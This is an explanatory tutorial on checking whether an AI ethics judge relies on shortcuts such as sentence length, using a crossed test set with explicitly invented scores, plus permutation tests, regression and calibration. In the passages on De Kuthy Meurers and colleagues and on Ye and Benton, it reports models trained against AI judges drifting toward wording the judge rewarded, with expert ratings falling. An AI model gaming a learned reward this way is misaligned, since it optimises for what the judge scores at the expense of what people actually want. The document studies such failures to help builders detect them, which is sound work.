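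A small training set doesn't limit how many sentences the builder can use to test the trained judge, because the builder can write new ones and score them for free. Editing sentences is also cheap, since Ravuru and Srivastava spent less than $10 in model fees on a full run of the MultiNLI pipeline. With a few dozen contrast pairs, the builder could check whether padding a sentence lowers its score, but this wouldn't show how the effect of length compares with the effect of a good reason.

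The most informative texts are ones where the suspected shortcut predicts the wrong label. Before making any edits, Ravuru and Srivastava check whether a model still gives the shortcut's label on such texts. The builder's five exceptions to the length rule are of this kind, but the judge has already trained on all of them, so the builder needs to write new ones.

### A crossed test with eighty sentences

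A crossed test set contains every combination of the target property and a suspected shortcut in equal numbers. Suppose the builder takes 20 incidents and writes four new sentences about each, one for every combination of length and soundness. The table shows one incident and the invented results for all 80 sentences. The score is the judge's probability of approval, and the judge approves anything above 0.5.

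| Group | Example | Mean score | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, sound | "I admitted the mistake because the customer was overpaying" | 0.92 | 20 of 20 |
| Short, unsound | "I hid the mistake because the customer wasn't checking" | 0.71 | 4 of 20 |
| Long, sound | "I told my manager about the mistake straight away, since the customer would otherwise have paid for it" | 0.38 | 6 of 20 |
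| Long, unsound | "I kept quiet about the mistake for a week, since the customer would probably never have noticed it" | 0.12 | 19 of 20 |

The builder should finish the sentences before looking at any scores, then ask a second reader who hasn't seen the scores to label them for soundness. If the two readers disagree about a sentence, it is better to replace it than to argue. The long sentences should be no longer than those in the training set, because otherwise a low score might only mean that the judge has never seen sentences that long.

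The effect of shortness is the average score of the short sentences minus the average score of the long ones:

$$\frac{0.92+0.71}{2}-\frac{0.38+0.12}{2} = 0.815-0.250 = 0.565$$

The effect of soundness is the same calculation with the groups paired the other way:

$$\frac{0.92+0.38}{2}-\frac{0.71+0.12}{2} = 0.650-0.415 = 0.235$$

Suppose the scores within a group have a standard deviation of 0.25, pooled over the four groups. It has to be a pooled figure, because 20 scores that average 0.92 and all lie above 0.5 can't spread that widely. Each effect compares 40 sentences with 40 others, so each has a standard error of

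$$0.25\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{40}+\tfrac{1}{40}} \approx 0.056$$

The 95% confidence intervals are about 0.46 to 0.67 for shortness and 0.13 to 0.34 for soundness, so both exclude zero. The judge has learned something associated with soundness, but it gives shortness more than twice as much weight.

Subtracting one effect from the other leaves 0.33, the gap between the short unsound sentences (0.71) and the long sound ones (0.38). This judge typically scores a short bad reason well above a long good one. The gap has a standard error of about 0.08, perhaps a little more if those two groups vary more than the others.

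Soundness raises the score by 0.21 among short sentences and by 0.26 among long ones. The difference of 0.05 has a standard error of 0.11, so there is no sign that the judge detects soundness better at one length than at the other. Scores close to 1 have little room to rise, though, so the builder could repeat the calculation with the probe's raw scores, which have no upper limit.

The judge is right on 39 of 40 sentences when length and soundness point to the same verdict, but on only 10 of 40 when they point to opposite verdicts. A judge guessing at random would do that badly on those 40 only about once in 900 attempts, so this one is following length rather than guessing. Li and colleagues propose a scale for shortcut bias on which 0 means no errors and 1 means that the judge uses only the shortcut. Calculated over every possible pairing of the sentences, this judge's shortcut bias is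 0.74.

Overall accuracy on the crossed test is 61%, which on its own would look like an ordinary weak judge. On new sentences collected in the same way as the original forty, the judge would look good. Length agrees with the label on 87.5% of those, so its expected accuracy is

$$0.875 \times 0.975 + 0.125 \times 0.25 \approx 0.88$$

A held-out accuracy of 88% is thus compatible with a judge that gets three-quarters of the hard cases wrong.

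These standard errors treat the 80 sentences as independent, but each incident supplies four of them. The builder can instead calculate both effects for each incident and treat the 20 values of each effect as the sample. This usually gives smaller standard errors, because some incidents score high or low in all four versions, and subtracting scores within an incident removes that variation.

### Crossing familiarity and tone

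The test separates soundness from length but not from every other feature. In the example, the sound sentences contain "admitted" and "told", and the unsound ones contain "hid" and "kept quiet", so some of the 0.235 could be a response to tone.

The builder would write another set of sentences that varies soundness and tone independently while keeping length fixed. "I reported him because his dog was starving" is sound and unpleasant, while "I happily kept her lovely scarf because it suited me" is unsound and pleasant. To test familiarity, the builder would keep the reason but change how common the words are, so that "I stopped because he was hurt" becomes "I halted because he was lacerated". The builder would check the word choices against a list of word frequencies. "Lacerated" implies a more specific injury than "hurt", which shows how hard it is to change familiarity alone.

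A single set of 80 sentences can test soundness, length, tone and familiarity together. These features have 16 combinations, and the set has five sentences for each. Every feature still divides the set into two groups of 40, so if the scores vary as much as before, all four effects have the same standard error of 0.056. However, five sentences are too few to learn much about any one combination, and some combinations are hard to write naturally. For example, a short, pleasant, unsound sentence made of rare words will probably sound odd, and the judge may react to the oddness.

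### Four cheaper checks and what they miss

Writing and labelling 80 sentences could easily take a day. Some quicker checks need only the original collection or some unlabelled text. These are worth running first, provided the builder knows what they can't detect.

#### Shuffled labels

The label-shuffling test used for the surface-only baseline can also be applied to the judge. If the judge's cross-validated accuracy with shuffled labels is at least as high as with the real labels in $k$ of $M$ shuffles, the p-value is $(k+1)/(M+1)$. *Interpretable machine learning predicts Parkinson's disease severity using motion-corrected QSM MRI* (2026) used 200 shuffles, so its smallest possible p-value was 1/201, or about 0.005.

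Any choice between settings has to be repeated each time the labels are shuffled. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) compared shuffling with and without this step on one dataset and found that including it raised the average score under shuffled labels by 0.044. The conclusion didn't change because the real score was far above both distributions of shuffled scores, but a score closer to chance could have stopped being statistically significant.

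This check is good at exposing results that are due to luck. In *Cross-validation failure*, Varoquaux (2017) used brain scans of someone viewing faces and places, and inverted the labels in every second session so that no classifier should have beaten 50% accuracy. He then tried almost fifty standard variants of the analysis. The best reached 52% with all 12 sessions, but one reached 71% with only four.

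A permutation test cannot show whether a judge relies on a shortcut. *Classifier Selection with Permutation Tests* (2017) defines the test's null hypothesis as the claim that the texts and labels are independent. In the builder's examples, length predicts approval, so the texts and labels are not independent, and a judge that only counted words would pass with a very low p-value.

#### Refitting on resampled data

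Another check is to draw 40 sentences from the collection with replacement, refit the probe, and repeat this about a hundred times. Each draw contains about 25 different sentences. The builder then looks at how much the verdicts on a few new sentences vary between refits. If the cyclist sentence passes in 55 refits and fails in 45, its verdict depends on which examples were drawn, so it is unreliable.

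A stable verdict is weaker evidence than an unstable one. Nearly every draw of training examples will contain the same link between length and approval, so a verdict based on length can be very stable. *Molecules Meet Language* (2026) refitted probes for chemical properties 100 times and found that their directions hardly moved for nearly all the properties, but it warns that a stable direction can still be confounded.

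#### Regression on unlabelled text

The builder can also use the judge to score a few thousand sentences, then fit a regression that predicts the score from length, word frequency, sentiment and so on. This needs no new labels, and the large sample gives precise estimates.

In the most relevant study, *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained Gemma-4 4B, a small language model, to argue about moral dilemmas taken from novels, and the model itself judged which of its arguments were better. On a separate set of arguments that people had rated, it picked the one people preferred in 78.5% of the pairs where it gave a consistent answer, and in 93% of those where people's preference was strongest.

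They then regressed the training reward on features of the wording. Words of obligation, such as "must" and "should", had the strongest association with reward. Over training, the answers used more of these words, even after adjusting for length, and used "because" less. Meanwhile, the model's accuracy at matching fables to their morals fell slightly, from 56.5% to 53.4%. Among the features significantly associated with reward, 82% changed in the direction associated with higher reward, as one would expect if the way the judge scored wording were shaping the answers, though the regression can't prove that the judge rewarded "must" for its own sake.

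Like a surface-only baseline, regression can test only the features included in it. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that length had the strongest association with people's ratings of chatbot replies, although it was not covered in the survey of their priorities. The researchers could find this only because they had measured length anyway.

A regression coefficient also doesn't establish that a feature causes a judge's score to change. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* regressed judges' scores for stories on sentence length and other features, and describes its coefficients as "associations, not causal effects". In ordinary text, short sentences differ from long ones in subject as well as length, so a coefficient for length can reflect both. The crossed test avoids this problem because its builder makes length and soundness independent.

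This check is more informative when a builder runs it on the judge both before and after fine-tuning. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) trained a reward model on pairs in which the preferred reply was politer, longer and more hedged. The correlation between the model's preferences and hedging words rose from 0.07 to 0.26. The model already favoured longer replies before this training, so someone who tested only the finished model could have wrongly attributed that preference to the new data.

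#### Reading the highest-scoring texts

The last check is to score a large pool of text and read the highest-scoring sentences, which takes only a few minutes. If the top 20 of 10,000 are remarks like "What a lovely morning", the judge is probably rewarding something other than ethical content. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues did the equivalent with photographs. The images that best matched their standard "car" probe were broad street scenes with roads, buildings and greenery, while those that best matched a probe trained on outlines of the cars showed shiny metal.

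People readily see patterns in such lists, including patterns that mean little. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), the sentences that most activated one of BERT's neurons looked like song titles in one dataset but had nothing to do with song titles in another. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), annotators in that work found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top-scoring sentences for individual coordinates of BERT's embeddings and 82% of those for random directions, compared with 14% of sets of random sentences. A probe with arbitrary weights would therefore usually produce a list with an apparent theme.

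The builder should use pools from several sources and read the top sentences for a few random directions as a comparison. Reading sentences from the middle and bottom of the range also helps. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) had a language model describe what activates a feature, then tested how well the description identified new examples. For one feature, a description based only on top examples was 74% accurate, while one based on the whole range was 93% accurate. For a food-related feature, the description based on top examples was more accurate, at 89% compared with 54%.

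### Adding the missing sentences

If the judge fails the crossed test, the 40 labeled sentences on which length and soundness disagree are the kind its training set lacked. Adding 30 of them, 15 short unsound and 15 long sound, is enough to balance the training set by length. If all 40 were added, the 12-word rule would be right on only 35 of 80 sentences, and the new judge could learn a mild preference for long sentences.

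Ravuru and Srivastava repaired their classifiers in much the same way. For each pattern a model used, they drew equal numbers of examples with every combination of pattern and label, then retrained only the model's final layer. This worked well on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled toxic or not, in which mentions of groups such as Muslims or gay people act as shortcuts. BERT's accuracy on its worst group of comments rose from 59% to 72%, about as high as an earlier team had reached with groups labelled by hand. On MultiNLI, the same treatment lowered BERT's ordinary accuracy by 3.4 points without a compensating gain.

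The builder's probe is effectively just a final layer, so balanced examples can't help if the embedding lacks information about soundness. Whitening the embeddings changes little with so few examples, so it can't replace the new sentences.

Erasing a shortcut from the representation is riskier when the shortcut overlaps with the target. When Ravuru and Srivastava erased the directions linked to sentiment words from the film-review model, its accuracy fell from 92% to 72%. An ethical judge could also lose accuracy if its builder erased tone, since unpleasant words like "injured" and "starving" often describe the reason to act.

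Builders can also easily overcorrect. Wang, Donoway and Murfet compared their reweighting of a reward model's training data with a cruder version based on length alone. The length-only version raised accuracy by 30 points on comparisons where the wrong reply had the richer style, but lowered it by 41 points where the right reply had the richer style. A builder who retested only the sentences that the old judge got wrong would miss a loss like this, so the retest needs all four groups.

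The repaired judge also needs to be tested on fresh sentences. Once the builder has trained on some of the 80 sentences, or used them to choose between several repaired judges, they no longer give a fair estimate of accuracy. If the repaired judge gets 34 of 40 fresh disagreement sentences right, the 95% interval for its accuracy on such sentences runs from 70% to 94%. That would be a real improvement on the earlier 25%, though the error rate could still plausibly be as high as 30%.

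A repaired judge can still rely on another feature, as the work on bias substitution in reward models found. The builder should therefore repeat the tests for tone and familiarity as well as length.

### Fitting two numbers instead of 769

The builder may do better to drop the probe and prompt an existing language model to rate soundness, using the forty labels only to adjust its ratings. Because this fits so little to the labels, it is much less likely to learn a shortcut from them.

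Van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments*, tested a very simple version. They write each machine verdict as a row of a matrix $Z$, with a one in the column for that verdict and zeros elsewhere, do the same for the human labels in $Y$, and calculate

$$\hat W = (Z^\top Z + \lambda I)^{-1} Z^\top Y$$

with $\lambda$ set to one millionth. Since each row has only a single one, the entry of $\hat W$ for a machine verdict and a human label is almost exactly the share of times that the label accompanied the verdict. The method then picks the largest entry, so it amounts to replacing each verdict with the human label that most often went with it.

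A mapping from model labels to human labels, learned from up to 100 labelled examples per task, raised agreement with people by an average of 142% across 29 tasks and three language models. That average is a little misleading because agreement on a few tasks started near zero. In one, a nurse had labelled many replies to medical questions "not medical", where the models said "non-serious". The mapping learned to translate one label into the other, and Claude 3 Sonnet's agreement rose from 6% to 80%, with large gains from only one or two examples per category. This task and one about the fluency of summaries account for nearly nine-tenths of Claude 3 Sonnet's average gain. On the fluency task, all three models ended up at about 80% agreement, which is what would happen if the mapping had learned to give the most common human rating every time.

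Adding one labelled example per category to the prompt changed average agreement by only about one percent, up or down depending on the model. Van den Burg and colleagues did not try to optimise the prompts, so better instructions might have helped more.

A mapping from verdicts has almost nothing to offer a judge that only says "approve" or "reject". It can keep the two verdicts, swap them, or give the same answer to everything. On the one benchmark of this kind where the models chose between two answers, it changed nothing. The builder should instead ask for a rating $r$ from 0 to 10 and fit a logistic regression with two numbers:

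$$P(\text{approve}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(ar+b)}}$$

By Cover's formula, a classifier that uses one number per sentence can produce at most 80 of the 1.1 trillion possible labellings of forty sentences. If such a classifier uses the language model's ratings and labels nearly all forty sentences correctly, the ratings must carry information about the labels.

Other work supports keeping the adjustment small. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) found that plain logistic regression on a prompted judge's output probabilities beat the judge's raw verdicts when there were few human labels. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) found that simple methods for combining several judges often captured most of the useful signal, although many of the differences were small. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) also points out that a fine-tuned judge must be retrained whenever the criteria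 or the underlying model changes, while an adjustment of this kind does not change the model's weights.

Fitting $a$ and $b$ can't introduce a preference for short sentences, because the fit doesn't use the text of the sentence. But it also can't remove a preference the language model already has. If the model rates short bad reasons above long good ones, no choice of $a$ and $b$ will rank both groups correctly while keeping the rest in order. The prompted judge therefore also has to pass the crossed test.

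### Writing down the reasons

The forty labels record what the builder decided but not why. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, give some evidence that the missing explanations matter. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to write short stories, with another copy of the same model as the judge. A much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, stood in for a human expert with limited time. Opus scored each story and wrote a detailed assessment of it.

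One version of the judge learned only from the expert's scores. Within 200 steps of training against it, the expert's opinion of the stories began to fall, and this happened again after every update with fresh scores. Judges that learned to reproduce the expert's written assessments worked much better. With the same amount of data, training against them improved the stories as much as training directly on the expert's scores. In a smaller experiment that started from 3,000 assessments, judges recovered about 80% of that improvement, and they did equally well when Ye and Benton gave them the written comments without the scores.

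The judge trained on scores produced a number directly, while the others wrote an assessment before giving a score, so some of the benefit may come from that extra reasoning rather than from the difference in training. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice, used a language model as the expert, and needed thousands of its assessments. The failure appeared when the judge was used to train another model, which a builder who only scores finished sentences doesn't do.

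Their experiments with prompts used a number of examples closer to the builder's, and the gains were smaller. Each grading guide drew on ten of the expert's assessments, though choosing between guides and monitoring the training took about 3,000. The guides recovered up to 35% of the possible improvement for Qwen3-8B, compared with 8% for the original prompt. When the stronger Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote research plans instead of stories, the guides did no better than the original prompt. Choosing the ten examples on which the judge and the expert disagreed most, rather than ten at random, made no clear difference, and results varied more between two guides written from the same examples.

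The builder can write forty short explanations quickly while labelling the examples. For instance, the builder could note next to the sentence about missing money that the risk of being caught is irrelevant. A prompted judge, unlike a linear probe, can apply that note to sentences of any length.
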